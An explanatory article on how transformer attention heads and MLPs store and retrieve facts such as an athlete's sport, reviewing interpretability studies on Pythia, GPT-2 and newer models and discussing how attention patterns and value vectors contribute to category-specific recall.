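# How transformers store and retrieve category-specific facts through attention and value vectors

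## What an attention head contributes when a model recalls a fact

In factual recall, a language model completes a sentence with information that the sentence does not contain. When a model continues "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of" with "basketball", the answer comes from the model's weights, the numbers learned in training. Researchers usually split such a fact into a subject (Michael Jordan), a relation (plays the sport of) and an attribute (basketball).

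Most current language models are transformers, a type of neural network in which components called attention heads carry information from one position in the text to another. When a model recalls an athlete's sport, some heads carry that information from the athlete's name to the end of the prompt, where the model predicts the next word. Such a head may be narrow, raising the score of "basketball" for basketball players but doing almost nothing for baseball players. A head's output depends on both where it attends and what it copies from there, so either or both could make it narrow.

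### From tokens to a prediction

A transformer works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words. The Michael Jordan prompt is about eight tokens long and ends in "of". An embedding table turns each token into a vector, a list of hundreds of numbers in a small model and thousands in a large one. Each position in the prompt then has its own vector, which is updated from layer to layer. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this vector the residual stream. Every layer takes its input from the stream and adds its output back, so at any depth the stream is the sum of the original embedding and the outputs of all earlier layers. The paper develops its analysis from this property using toy models with only attention and at most two layers, but the algebra for a single head also applies to full-sized models.

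Each layer of a full-sized model contains attention heads and a multi-layer perceptron, or MLP. The MLP works on one position at a time. It multiplies the stream by one matrix, applies a nonlinear function, and multiplies the result by a second matrix to get the vector that it adds back. *Deep Learning Models Also Recall Features* (Beckmann, 2026) gives an idealised version of the basketball case, in which the input matrix detects that "Michael" and "Jordan" occur together, and the output matrix then adds directions in the stream that stand for playing basketball or for the Chicago Bulls. The attention heads in a layer run in parallel and are the only components that move information between positions. Each position can draw only on itself and earlier positions.

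After the last layer, the model multiplies the residual stream at the final token by the unembedding, a matrix with one column for each token in the vocabulary. This gives each token a raw score, called a logit, and the softmax function converts the logits into probabilities. A token whose logit is one higher than another's is about 2.7 times as probable.

The final stream is a sum and the unembedding is linear, so the logit for "basketball" is also a sum, with one term for each head, one for each MLP and one for the original embedding (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024, *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*). Direct logit attribution uses a head's term to measure how much the head's output, sent straight to the final layer, raises or lowers the word's score. It ignores the head's indirect effects through the input of later layers, and it treats a rescaling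 step (layer normalisation) as constant, although the rescaling varies a little from prompt to prompt.

### The head equation

Take one head and the last position of the prompt, the token "of". In the notation of Ferrando and colleagues, lightly simplified, the head's output there is

$$\text{out}_{\text{end}} = \sum_{j \le \text{end}} a_{\text{end},j}\; x_j\, W_V\, W_O$$

The vector $x_j$ is the residual stream at position $j` as it enters the head's layer. The matrix $W_V$ compresses it to the head's size, often 64 or 128 numbers. The product $x_j W_V$ is the value vector, which is what the head would copy from position $j$ if it attended there. $W_O$ expands the value vector back to full width so the model can add it to the stream at "of". The attention weight is $a_{\text{end},j}$. The weights are never negative and sum to one over all available positions, including the last. Together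 they make up the attention pattern.

A separate calculation produces the weights:

$$a_{\text{end},j} = \text{softmax}_j\!\left(\frac{(x_{\text{end}} W_Q)(x_j W_K)^{\top}}{\sqrt{d_h}}\right)$$

Here $W_Q$ turns the stream at the end of the prompt into a query, $W_K$ turns the stream at position $j$ into a key, and $d_h$ is the head's working size. The better a key matches the query, the more weight its position gets. (The formula leaves out the adjustment for token order that models also make.)

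An attention head's four weight matrices fall into two pairs, which Elhage and colleagues named the QK circuit (query and key weights) and the OV circuit (output and value weights). The QK circuit determines the attention pattern, and the OV circuit determines what the head writes from a position it attends to. With the attention pattern fixed, the head is a linear map from the residual stream at earlier positions to the residual stream at the final position.

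The two circuits have separate weights, but $W_K$ and $W_V$ both act on the same $x_j$. This matters for basketball heads because the stream at "Jordan" may already contain a direction that stands for basketball, and either matrix can pick it up. The head attends more to basketball players if the key matrix picks up that direction, while the value matrix can use it to change what the head copies from them. The algebra allows a head to do both, one, or neither.

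"Jordan" comes before the relation, "plays the sport of", and information travels only forwards, so the value vector at "Jordan" is the same whatever relation follows. The relation can therefore change what the head brings from that token only through the query, and hence the attention weight. *Summing Up The Facts* (Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda, 2023) found that this control can be weak in Pythia 2.8B, an openly released model with 2.8 billion weights. On the prompt "Michael Jordan is from the country of", some heads still wrote "basketball" to a significant degree, though the relation did sometimes affect such heads through the attention pattern.

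### Recall in three steps

The usual account of how the attribute becomes available for copying dates from 2022 and 2023. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) studied GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion weights. They ran each prompt normally, then with random noise added to the subject's embeddings, and then with the same noise but with one internal vector restored to its normal value. Over 1,000 factual statements, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring the residual stream only at the last token of the subject in layer 15 recovered 8.7 points. MLPs accounted for most of the effect at that token, peaking at 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention. Attention mattered more in the upper layers at the last token of the prompt. They proposed that MLPs in the middle layers recall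 properties of the subject and that attention in higher layers copies those properties to the end of the prompt.

That left open how the model uses the relation. In *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) blocked the last position from attending to chosen parts of the prompt, a few layers at a time, in GPT-2 and the 6-billion-parameter GPT-J. Blocking the subject in the middle and upper layers cut the probability of the model's answer by up to 60 per cent. Blocking the other tokens in earlier layers cut it by 35 to 45 per cent. The relation therefore reaches the end of the prompt before the information about the subject does.

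When the vector at the subject's last token was passed through the unembedding, close to half of the 50 top-scoring tokens in the later layers were words associated with the subject. For the American football player Joe Montana, these included "NFL", "quarterback" and "football". Cancelling the early MLP outputs at that token reduced the share of associated words by about 88 per cent, while cancelling the attention outputs reduced it by less than 30 per cent.

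Early layers, mostly through their MLPs, first build up a description of the subject at its last token. The relation then reaches the end of the prompt, and later heads move an attribute from the subject to the end. In GPT-2, Geva and colleagues found that for 68.2 per cent of queries, the combined attention output of at least one layer had the model's eventual answer as its top word, against 31.3 per cent for the MLPs. In the cases where attention did this, the right attribute ranked only about 1,000th on average when the researchers read the subject's vector directly. The attention layers therefore select the attribute rather than just forwarding whatever is most prominent, and the head equation allows this selection to happen in two places.

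In December 2023, Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported broadly the same process in Pythia 2.8B. The team tested the model on 1,500 baseball, basketball and American football players and reported that early layers look up the sport at the last token of the player's name.

Newer models mostly fit this pattern, though researchers disagree about Qwen, the model family from the Chinese company Alibaba. Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025), in *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, tested 17 models and found the early MLP site in the GPT and LLaMA families. In small models based on Qwen, however, early attention layers contributed more than MLPs at the subject's last token. Severing those attention layers made little difference in one experiment, and the claim rests on the restoration results and a further test that blocked the modules' outputs. Park and Jo (2026),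 in *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, traced a larger Qwen model and found that the early MLP site was the main one and early attention was secondary. The disagreement is about how the models build their description of the subject. There is less doubt about the last step, because Park and Jo found a late site dominated by attention, at the answer position, in all four models they examined in detail, including two that do not generate text from left to right.

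### Three accounts of a basketball head

Consider a head that raises "basketball" for basketball players and for hardly anyone else. If nearly all of its useful output comes from the last token of the name, its effect on the "basketball" logit is roughly

$$\text{effect} \approx a \times g, \qquad g = x_{\text{name}}\, W_V\, W_O\, u$$

where $a$ is the attention weight from the end of the prompt to that token and $u$ is the unembedding column for "basketball". The quantity $g$ is the push towards "basketball" that the head would give at full attention.

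On the value account, the head attends equally to all athletes, but its value vectors differ by sport, so all the selectivity is in $g$. Preliminary experiments in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) make such a head plausible. The researchers isolated directions in the residual stream of an 18-layer model that respond to basketball, baseball and tennis, and passed each through the heads' OV circuits. The same heads produced words related to each sport when given that sport's direction. A head specific to basketball would only need an OV circuit that passes on the basketball direction and drops the others.

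In the pattern account, by contrast, the head writes much the same thing whenever it fires, but its attention differs by sport, so the selectivity is in $a$. Attention weights must sum to one, so a head that doesn't attend to the name must attend to something else. Google DeepMind found that the six heads with the largest direct effect attended mostly to the last token of the athlete's name and otherwise to a resting position, either the marker that opens the text or a line break. Attending to a resting position effectively turns the head off, but this finding doesn't show whether the athlete's sport determines when that happens.

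On the joint account, attention and value both differ by sport, and the head's output depends on their product. Moderate differences in each can therefore multiply into a large difference in output.

| | Basketball player (Michael Jordan) | Baseball player (Babe Ruth) | Physicist (Stephen Hawking) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value account | High attention; strong push towards "basketball" | Equally high attention; little or no push | Little or no push; attention may be high or low |
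| Pattern account | High attention; strong push | Low attention; the push would be strong if the head attended | Low attention; the push would be strong if the head attended |
| Joint account | High attention; strong push | Lower attention and a weaker push | Lower attention and a weaker push |

Hawking, the physicist, is a useful case because he separates "plays basketball" from "is an athlete". The value account makes a claim only about athletes, so a head could satisfy it while attending to every personal name or only to sportspeople. The pattern account is easier to refute because, in its strict form, it predicts that forcing the head to attend to Hawking's name should yield "basketball". In a similar test, Chughtai and colleagues fixed a head's attention at one on the subject's last token and looked at which words its OV circuit favoured. For Hawking, a sport head in Pythia 2.8B produced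 no sport. This counts against the strict pattern account for that head, at least for the distinction between athletes and non-athletes, but provides little evidence about the distinction between basketball and baseball. The same paper describes a head, number 17 in layer 22, that writes "basketball" and no other sport, but all three accounts predict that a head would write only one sport.

Most methods for finding important heads start with a head's total output, which can't show whether the attention weight, the push from the value vector or both differ between athletes. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a head adds 2.0 to the "basketball" logit for Jordan, from an attention weight of 0.8 and a push of 2.5, but adds only 0.2 for Ruth. That 0.2 could come from a smaller push (0.8 × 0.25, the value account), a smaller attention weight (0.08 × 2.5, the pattern account) or both (0.25 × 0.8,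 the joint account). Because the same proportional fall in either factor lowers the total equally, measuring totals for more athletes wouldn't distinguish the three accounts.

Looking at the whole output vector instead of a single logit helps somewhat. If the head wrote "baseball" for Ruth as strongly as it wrote "basketball" for Jordan, differing values would be the natural explanation. But a head that works only for basketball players writes very little for Ruth, and the direction of such a small output isn't very informative. Part of that output will also come from the resting position, whose value vector may push slightly for or against "basketball". Chughtai and colleagues split the output by source token to separate what a head takes from the subject from what it takes from the relation. This doesn't help enough either, because the share from "Jordan" is still an attention weight multiplied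 by a value vector. Telling the accounts apart requires measuring the attention weight and the value vector separately for the same athletes, then replacing one while holding the other fixed.

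## Choosing the facts and finding the heads that write the answer

A head that promotes "basketball" after "Michael Jordan plays the sport of" can be category-specific in two senses. It is specific to a subject category if it responds to basketball players but not to baseball players. It is specific to a relation category if it responds when the answer should be a sport but not when it should be a country. A head can have either property without the other, so each needs its own test. Researchers test for the first by keeping "plays the sport of" and changing the athlete, and for the second by keeping "Michael Jordan" and changing the relation.

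The value, pattern and joint accounts all concern subject category. Relation category still matters for them, because changing the relation can affect what a head takes from "Jordan" only through the attention weight. If a study varies both athletes and relations, attention may differ between prompts because of the wording, and researchers could wrongly attribute that difference to the athlete's sport.

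### Two datasets

The prompts in the dataset that Google DeepMind described in December 2023 differ only in their subject, an athlete's name. The team took several thousand athletes from Wikidata, the structured database that accompanies Wikipedia, and kept 1,500 baseball, basketball and American football players for whom Pythia 2.8B gave the right sport a probability above 50 per cent. Each prompt began with a solved example, "Fact: Tiger Woods plays the sport of golf", and then put the athlete's name in the same sentence. The example made the model much more accurate. Without it, the team remarked informally, the model often put significant probability on "his" or "her". The team chose golf because it favours none of the three sports under test.

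In a February 2024 paper, Chughtai and colleagues used far fewer prompts but ten relations. They report 106 handwritten prompts, although the subject counts in their list of relations add up to 93. Fifteen prompts ask for a sport, and the others ask for facts such as a country, a capital, a league, a university or the main nutrient in a food. Some subjects appear under more than one relation (LeBron James has a sport and a country), and these repeats allow a test of relation category. Such subjects are hard to find because a model can usually recall only one or two facts about a person reliably.

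| | Google DeepMind | Chughtai and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Size | 1,500 athletes | 106 prompts, 15 of them about sport |
| Relations | One | Ten |
| Start of the prompt | A solved example about golf | "Fact:" |
| Filter | Right sport above 50% probability | Right answer among the top ten tokens |
| Main measure | Logit difference between two sports | Logit of the right answer, compared with other attributes |
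| Better suited to testing | Subject category | Relation category |

Fifteen athletes spread over several sports are too few to estimate how a head treats basketball players as a group. The larger dataset has only one relation, so we can't use it to test whether a head would also write "basketball" when the prompt asks where Jordan comes from.

Both studies kept only prompts that the model got right, or nearly right, which introduces a bias. Google DeepMind gave the example of 1,000 athletes whom the model doesn't know. If it guessed at random among three sports, about 333 guesses would be correct and enter the dataset as known facts. The 50 per cent threshold reduces the problem, because a model that is guessing usually spreads its probability more widely. Confident guesses can still get through, because the last token of a name is often evidence of the sport even before the model has processed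 it.

The filter also removes the baseball players that the model misclassifies as basketball players. A basketball head is most likely to fire for the wrong athlete on these prompts, so it will look more selective on the remaining prompts than it is on athletes in general. A study of selectivity would be better if it kept the rejected athletes as a separate group.

The top-ten filter is looser. For "Tom Brady plays the sport of", Pythia 2.8B ranked "football" first, but "golf", "baseball" and "hockey" were all in the top six. A model that raised the probability of sports in general could therefore place the right answer in the top ten even if it had stored nothing about Brady. In practice the right answer usually came first, so the loose filter probably mattered little here.

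### What a logit difference hides

Once the prompts are fixed, researchers need a number that measures how well the model is doing. For a basketball player paired with a baseball player, Google DeepMind used the difference between two logits:

$$\text{LD} = \text{logit}(\text{basketball}) - \text{logit}(\text{baseball})$$

This measure is useful because it is linear in the logits, so the contributions of different components can be added together. It also stays the same if every logit rises by the same amount, as it should, because such a rise doesn't change the probabilities.

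The logit difference also cancels anything that raises both sports equally. Suppose a head adds 3 to the logits of "basketball" and "baseball" and nothing to that of "his". The head contributes nothing to the logit difference, but without it the model might have continued the sentence with "his". Chughtai and colleagues make this criticism of earlier work on a different task, in which the model has to supply one of two names. The logit difference between the names isolates how the model picks the right name but leaves out how it settles on a name rather than some other word. To recall a sport, the model similarly has to favour sports over other words and basketball over other sports.

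Measuring a head by the difference between two answers' logits can hide most of its contribution. One of their examples is head 15 in layer 22 of Pythia 2.8B, which is among the more important heads for sport prompts. On the Michael Jordan prompt, the part of its output that came from his name added 0.397 to the "basketball" logit, 0.354 to "football" and 0.336 to "soccer". The name's contribution to the difference between basketball and football is only 0.043, because it raised both logits by similar amounts.

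For subject category, the logit difference is still the better measure, because a head that raises the logits for all sports equally doesn't distinguish basketball players from anyone else. But a head can also increase the difference by lowering the "baseball" logit without changing the "basketball" logit, and such a head shouldn't be called a basketball head. Reporting the two logits separately as well, each relative to the average over the vocabulary, reveals these cases.

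### Path patching the direct effects

To find the heads that write the sport, Google DeepMind used path patching, which replaces a component's output along one chosen path and leaves every other path alone. The procedure for a single head has four steps:

1. Run the model on a "clean" prompt about, say, the basketball player Tim Duncan, and record the logit difference between his sport and that of a second athlete.
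2. Run it on a "corrupted" prompt about the second athlete, chosen at random from those who play another sport. George Brett, a baseball player, would do.
3. Return to the Duncan run and replace the head's output at the final token with its output from the Brett run, but only on the path from the head straight to the unembedding. Later layers still receive the Duncan output.
4. Read the logit difference again. The drop is the head's direct effect.

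The team repeated this for every head and every MLP layer at the final token. If the final rescaling step stays constant, the result has a simple form:

$$\text{effect} \approx (o_{\text{clean}} - o_{\text{corrupted}}) \cdot (u_{\text{clean}} - u_{\text{corrupted}})$$

Here $o$ is the head's output on each prompt and $u$ is the unembedding column for each athlete's sport. The formula shows that path patching measures a contrast between two athletes. Suppose the invented head from earlier, which adds 2.0 to "basketball" for Jordan and 0.2 for Babe Ruth, does not affect "baseball". With Jordan as the clean prompt and Ruth as the corrupted one, its effect is 2.0 − 0.2 = 1.8. With the athletes swapped, the patch adds 1.8 to "basketball" in Ruth's run, which lowers his logit difference by 1.8. The head therefore appears equally important for both men, though it does almost nothing for Ruth in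 an ordinary run. For this reason, a breakdown of direct effects by sport should also separate them by the second athlete's sport.

Only a few components had much effect, and the team studied the six heads with the largest direct effects more closely. Because the patch changed only the path to the unembedding, these heads must write evidence for the right sport, or against a wrong one, without help from later layers. Later MLPs still mattered when the team let their effects spread through the rest of the network, so some processing does follow.

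The team also suggested a quicker search, which combines each head's OV circuit with the unembedding columns for the three sports and tests how well the result classifies athletes. They warned that this search is more likely to pick the wrong heads. With many heads to try, one may score well by chance, and some heads copy whatever they attend to, so they would classify well without taking part in the task.

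### Splitting a head's contribution by source token

Direct logit attribution gives a similar number from one run of the model, with no second athlete. A head's output is a weighted sum over positions, so the attribution also splits into one term for each position. Chughtai and colleagues built their study on this split. In the notation of the head equation, the contribution that a head makes to word $w$ from position $j$ is

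$$c_j(w) = \frac{1}{\sigma}\; a_{\text{end},j}\; x_j\, W_V\, W_O\, u_w$$

where $u_w$ is the unembedding column for the word and $\sigma$ stands for the final rescaling, treated as a constant. Adding $c_j(w)$ over all positions gives the head's total attribution. Adding it over the tokens of "Michael Jordan" gives the subject's share, and adding it over "plays the sport of" gives the relation's share.

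Head 15 in layer 22 illustrates the result. For Jordan, it added 1.43 to "basketball", of which 0.40 came from the name and 1.03 from the relation tokens. For the baseball player Mike Trout, it added 1.13 to "baseball", with 0.52 from the name and 0.60 from the relation tokens. For Tom Brady, the larger part came from the name, 0.89 of 1.46.

Attribution of this kind works only for components that write to the output directly. *InversionView* (Huang, Panwar and colleagues, 2024) shows this in GPT-2 small, where an earlier study had mapped the heads that complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". For one head that copies "Mary" to the end of the prompt, attribution placed the right name among the head's 30 most promoted words in 99.5 per cent of 1,000 prompts. For six heads that pass a name on to other heads, the figure was zero. Sport and country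 heads tend to write to the output directly, so this limit matters less for them. In upper-layer heads of GPT-2 XL, attribution often revealed the same information as the paper's own method.

### Subject heads, relation heads and mixed heads

The split by source token gives a way to classify heads. Chughtai and colleagues fixed a relation, averaged each head's contribution to the right answer over the prompts, and compared the two shares:

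$$r = \frac{\text{average contribution from the subject tokens}}{\text{average contribution from the relation tokens}}$$

Subject heads have a ratio above 10, and relation heads have a ratio below 0.1, which means the relation tokens supply more than ten times as much as the subject. Heads in between are mixed. Head 15 in layer 22 is mixed, with a ratio of about 0.8 over the three athletes above. The paper describes the boundaries as somewhat arbitrary, especially around the mixed heads. The definition doesn't use attention weights, although heads with a high ratio do attend mostly to the subject.

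Three of the subject heads that they examined for sport also appear in Google DeepMind's closer study: head 20 in layer 16, head 9 in layer 21 and head 17 in layer 22. Path patching with 1,500 athletes and attribution with 15 both identified these heads, so they are unlikely to be an artifact of the golf example or the choice of measure.

Relation heads promote many possible answers, and their output depends little on the subject. On the Michael Jordan prompt, the strongest relation head promoted "games" most. "Soccer" came sixth and "basketball" 31st, well behind "genres" and "ballet". Exchanging the outputs of the top five relation heads between athletes did not make the model worse on average. The MLPs at the last token behave similarly. Their combined output for Jordan ranked "Wrest", the beginning of "wrestling", first and "squash" second.

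Subject heads, by contrast, often ignore the relation. For example, some of them write "basketball" when the prompt is about Jordan's country. Chughtai and colleagues call this misfiring, and its effects are visible in the model's final ranking of words. After "Alan Turing is a professor at the university of", the model correctly ranked "Manchester" first, but "computer science" was 14th and "Bletchley Park" 30th, though neither is a university. These wrong answers do little harm because relation heads and MLPs don't boost them. Only a word that fits both the subject and the relation gets a boost from all of these components, which is why Chughtai and colleagues call recall "additive".

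A misfiring basketball head is specific to a subject category, not a relation category. The authors found only a few exceptions, all heads to do with countries. For example, head 2 in layer 17, which writes facts about countries, attended more to the subject when the prompt asked for a country or a city.

Huang and colleagues found something similar in GPT-2 XL with a different method. They trained a second model to take a head's output and generate sentences that would produce nearly the same output. The output encodes whatever those sentences have in common. If they name different footballers in different settings, for example, the output encodes "soccer" and little else. Of 25 important heads in the upper half of the model, six almost always carried information about the relation and five almost always about the subject, while the other 14 varied with the prompt. The information about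 the subject tended to be its best-known attribute, whether or not that was relevant to the prompt. In one case, a head's output still encoded "soccer" when the relation changed to the language a person speaks. The study examined only 25 heads, so others may well select by relation.

### How much each kind contributes

Over their whole dataset, Chughtai and colleagues attribute 18 per cent of the right answer's final logit to subject heads, 24 per cent to relation heads, 27 per cent to mixed heads and 30 per cent to MLPs. They left out several components that lower that logit, so the percentages are shares of what the included components contribute. The percentages are also averages over very different relations. Of the ten most important heads for sport, two are subject heads, one is a relation head and seven are mixed. For the country of a landmark, four are subject heads, two are relation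 heads and four are mixed.

The authors then removed each group's direct path to the output and measured the loss, which rises as the right answer becomes less probable. They removed only the direct path because later layers partly compensate when a whole component is removed. For the sport relation, the intact model had a loss of 0.68, which means it typically gave the right sport a probability of about 51 per cent.

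| Direct path removed | Increase in loss | Resulting loss | Typical probability of the right sport |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.68 | 51% |
| Subject heads | 17% | 0.79 | 45% |
| Relation heads | 254% | 2.41 | 9% |
| Mixed heads | 346% | 3.03 | 5% |
| MLPs | 483% | 3.97 | 2% |

(The last two columns follow from the published percentages, with the probability as a geometric mean.)

The athlete matters more than the table might suggest. Removing the subject heads raises the loss only a little, while removing the MLPs, which don't favour the right sport, raises it the most. This is largely because the loss compares "basketball" with every word in the vocabulary, so it counts the push towards sports in general, which a logit difference cancels. Without that push, words that aren't sports can overtake "basketball". Removing the subject heads also leaves in place seven mixed heads in the top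 ten that draw on the athlete's name.

The relative importance of the subject and relation heads depends on the question. When the prompt was about the athlete's league instead of the sport, removing the subject heads raised the loss by 170 per cent and removing the relation heads raised it by 97 per cent. Neither the overall shares nor the loss therefore reliably ranks heads by how much they help distinguish basketball from baseball. Repeating the ablations and measuring the logit difference between two sports would give a more reliable ranking.

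### When the relation tokens already hold the answer

Splitting by source token assumes that a head reads only information about the relation from "plays the sport of". But these tokens come after the athlete's name, and earlier heads can copy the sport onto them. By the upper layers, the residual stream at "sport" may contain "basketball" as well as the idea of a sport. The output of a later head that attends only to "sport" could then differ between basketball and baseball players, even though the head never attends to a name.

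This leakage seemed to make little difference to relation heads in Pythia 2.8B, but its effect was clearer in Pythia 6.9B, a larger model from the same family. There, Chughtai and colleagues found that head 6 in layer 26 took its output from the relation tokens but still wrote "basketball" for Michael Jordan and "soccer" for David Beckham. To find out why, they blocked information from passing from the name to the relation tokens by setting the attention between them to zero. The head then wrote the same set of sports for every player, with no preference for the right one, which showed that the player-specific part of its output had come from the leaked information.

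Leakage also affects mixed heads in the smaller model, though less consistently. The experiment blocked the same route, except for the last relation token, and measured where the right answer ranked among the words each head promoted from the relation tokens. For head 15 in layer 22, "football" fell from first to tenth for Tom Brady, and "baseball" from second to fourth for Mike Trout, but "basketball" rose from second to first for Jordan. Across 18 combinations of head and prompt, the right answer fell in 11, rose in three and did not change in four. The published average is a fall of 167 places, but it shrinks to nine without one case, in which India had ranked around 22,600th for the Taj Mahal.

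For the three accounts, this means that a head's attention to the last token of the name may not fully explain its output. Google DeepMind found that some of its six heads also attended noticeably to "plays" and "sport". A head could attend equally to every athlete's name and still favour basketball players because of information it reads at "sport". Blocking the route from the name to the relation tokens before measuring attention or values at the name rules this out.

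### Do the heads' outputs depend on the relation?

In *Tracing Relational Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models* (April 2026), Popovič and Färber tested four newer instruction-tuned models, three from Meta's Llama 3 family and one from Alibaba's Qwen3, with 1 to 8 billion weights. Their sentences came from FewRel, a collection labelled with relations such as "mother", "sport" or "crosses" (as a bridge crosses a river). The model first saw a sentence with its subject and object blanked out and then had to write the completed version. The researchers recorded what each attention head added to the residual stream just before the model wrote the object.

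They then trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that takes a weighted sum of its inputs, to identify the relation from these numbers. In the main test it chose among five relations after training on five examples of each, so guessing would score 20 per cent. A probe given each head's contribution separately reached 90 to 91 per cent in all four models, while one given the attention layers' output without the split into heads reached 75 to 87 per cent. When the researchers kept only the part of each head's contribution that came from the subject's last token, accuracy fell to about 65 per cent.

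The high figure shows that the heads' outputs together contain plenty of information about the relation at the point of recall. The gap between 91 and 65 per cent suggests that much of this information comes from tokens other than the end of the subject, as it would if relation heads supplied it. The result doesn't show that any one head serves a single relation, because the probe combines thousands of numbers from many heads. Popovič and Färber also point out that their analysis of the probe explains its decision, not the model's own computation. The advantage of separating the heads also depends on the amount of training data. With only one example of each relation, the separated contributions scored between 38 and 43 per cent, compared with 59 to 66 per cent for the combined attention output.

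Two features of the test mean that the 65 per cent does not establish that heads read different things from the subject depending on the relation. First, something with a constellation is usually a star, and something with a voice type is usually a singer, so the subject alone sometimes indicates the relation. Second, in the fill-in-the-blanks prompt, unlike the Michael Jordan one, the model has already processed the whole sentence when it writes the subject, so the value vector itself can contain the relation.

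The figure may also be too low, because keeping only the labelled token discards evidence from other names for the subject. In one sentence, the labelled subject was "World Serpent", but the probe's evidence came mainly from "Jörmungandr", another name for the same creature.

Similar relations are harder to tell apart. With 16 relations to choose from, the average F1 score, which combines missed cases and false alarms, dropped to between 67 and 72 per cent. "Sport" scored 70 to 76 per cent. In one case, the probe chose "sport" for a sentence about the hockey player Bob Bourne when the right label was the position he played. A head that responds to both relations might still be specific to sport in a broad sense, so a test of relation category has to include similar relations like these as well as very different ones, such as country.

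A cleaner test keeps the subject and changes only the relation. *Tracing How Language Models Integrate Temporal Anchors into Factual Recall* (2026) includes this test for facts that change over time. In each of four models, changing the relation altered how attention to the subject's last token was distributed across heads, and at every layer this shift was larger than the one from changing the year. Heads whose attention was especially sensitive to the relation also causally contributed to the right answer.

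This gives attention a larger role in selecting facts by relation than the few country heads in Pythia 2.8B would suggest. The two findings may be compatible because they rest on different standards. When Chughtai and colleagues kept Michael Jordan as the subject and changed the relation, several subject heads changed how much they attended to his name, but mostly with no recognisable connection to the question in the prompt. A head specific to sport as a relation category would have to attend more when the question is about sport, not just change its attention when the relation changes.

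## Where the athlete's sport is looked up

A later head can copy from the name token only what earlier layers have put there. If the residual stream at "Jordan" still contains only the name when the head attends to it, a later part of the model has to supply the sport. In 2023, Google DeepMind followed the residual stream at the last name token through each layer of Pythia 2.8B to find where the sport appears.

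### Reading the stream with a probe

The team's main tool was a linear probe that gives each sport a score. They took its weights from the model by combining the OV circuit of head 20 in layer 16, the main head that reads the sport out, with the unembedding columns for "baseball", "basketball" and "football". This probe needs no training data, and it detects the sport only in a form that the head can read. Researchers usually train a probe's weights on labelled athletes instead, which is quick, but a trained probe can pick up information that the model never uses.

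Just before layer 16, the probe predicted the right sport for 98 per cent of the athletes. Some of the errors probably come from long names. The model may recognise an athlete from the first four tokens of a five-token name, in which case the head attends to the fourth token while the probe is applied to the fifth.

The team then applied the same probe to earlier layers. It was right for about 90 per cent of athletes by layer 6 and improved little after layer 8. MLPs 8, 11 and 13 still contributed to what head 20 read from the name, and the team guesses that they amplify a sport signal already there.

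### Bringing the name tokens together

"Jordan" alone doesn't identify a basketball player, so the model has to bring "Michael" to the same position. Attention layers 0 and 1 do this, and ablating either one collapsed the model's ability to look up the sport.

In Pythia, the attention heads and the MLP of a layer run in parallel, so the MLP in layer 0 receives only the token's own embedding. Its output is the same every time that token occurs, which makes it a second embedding table. The MLP in layer 1 could in principle do more, but replacing its output with the mean over athletes reduced accuracy by only about four percentage points. According to Google DeepMind's companion post on individual neurons, this MLP seems to help later heads determine whether a name belongs to an athlete, and so whether to attend to it, but not which sport the athlete plays.

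For names of exactly two tokens, the team simplified further by freezing the attention patterns in layers 0 and 1 at their averages. The stream entering layer 2 at the surname is then a plain sum:

$$x_{\text{name}} \approx e_{\text{last}} + m_{\text{last}} + e_{\text{first}}A_0 + (e_{\text{first}} + m_{\text{first}})A_1 + b$$

Here $e$ is a token's ordinary embedding and $m$ is the layer 0 MLP's output for that token. $A_0$ and $A_1$ are weighted sums of the heads' OV circuits in layers 0 and 1, respectively, with each head weighted by its average attention from the surname to the first name. The constant $b$ comes from the marker that opens the text.

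Freezing the patterns had little effect on accuracy beyond the loss from averaging out MLP 1. The formula helps explain this, since the first name's identity is in $e_{\text{first}}$ and $m_{\text{first}}$, which pass through the value vectors, and the attention weights only scale their contribution. In a two-token name, the first name is always one position back, so a fixed weight works nearly as well as a variable one. The matrices also move first names into a different part of the stream from surnames, so later layers can distinguish "Duncan" the first name from "Duncan" the surname. The team didn't try the simplification on longer names, and it concerns only the early heads that assemble the name, not how later heads attend to athletes of different sports.

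### From a name to a sport

A sum of two names is a poor basis for a linear read-out. For any linear score $f$,

$$f(\text{Michael Jordan}) + f(\text{Tim Duncan}) = f(\text{Michael Duncan}) + f(\text{Tim Jordan})$$

If both basketball players score above some threshold, at least one of the invented names must too. The model therefore needs a nonlinear step that responds to "Michael" and "Jordan" together, and MLPs 2 to 6 appear to provide it.

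Google DeepMind tested this with two simplifications. The first removed everything before the athlete's name, including the example about Tiger Woods, so that the input was only an opening marker and a name such as "George Brett". The probe's accuracy fell only a little, so the model looks up the sport even when nothing in the text has mentioned sport. The second replaced all the attention outputs from layer 2 onwards with their averages, which also had little effect on accuracy. Once layers 0 and 1 have assembled the name, the MLPs at a single position can therefore do most of the remaining computation.

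| What remains of the model before the probe | Accuracy after layer 6 | Accuracy after layer 15 |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | About 90% | 98% |
| Name only, with no attention from layer 2 on | 85% | 94% |
| The same, with MLP 1 also averaged out | 81% | 90% |

The team chose layer 6 as the end of the lookup partly for convenience. Accuracy rises fairly smoothly as more layers are included, with smaller gains after about layer 5, and the team said almost any endpoint from layer 4 to layer 15 would have been defensible. The lookup has no sharp starting point either, because a surname's embedding often contains some hint of a sport before any layer has processed it.

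Other models partly share this pattern. *Too Late to Recall*, a 2025 paper, found an early site at the entity's tokens in every language model it tested. It found no such site in LLaVA models, which attach an image encoder to a language model, when the entity was presented as an image. In the Qwen-based models of Choe and colleagues, attention's contribution was concentrated in the fourth layer, so the division between early attention that gathers tokens and MLPs that look up facts may be less clear in those models.

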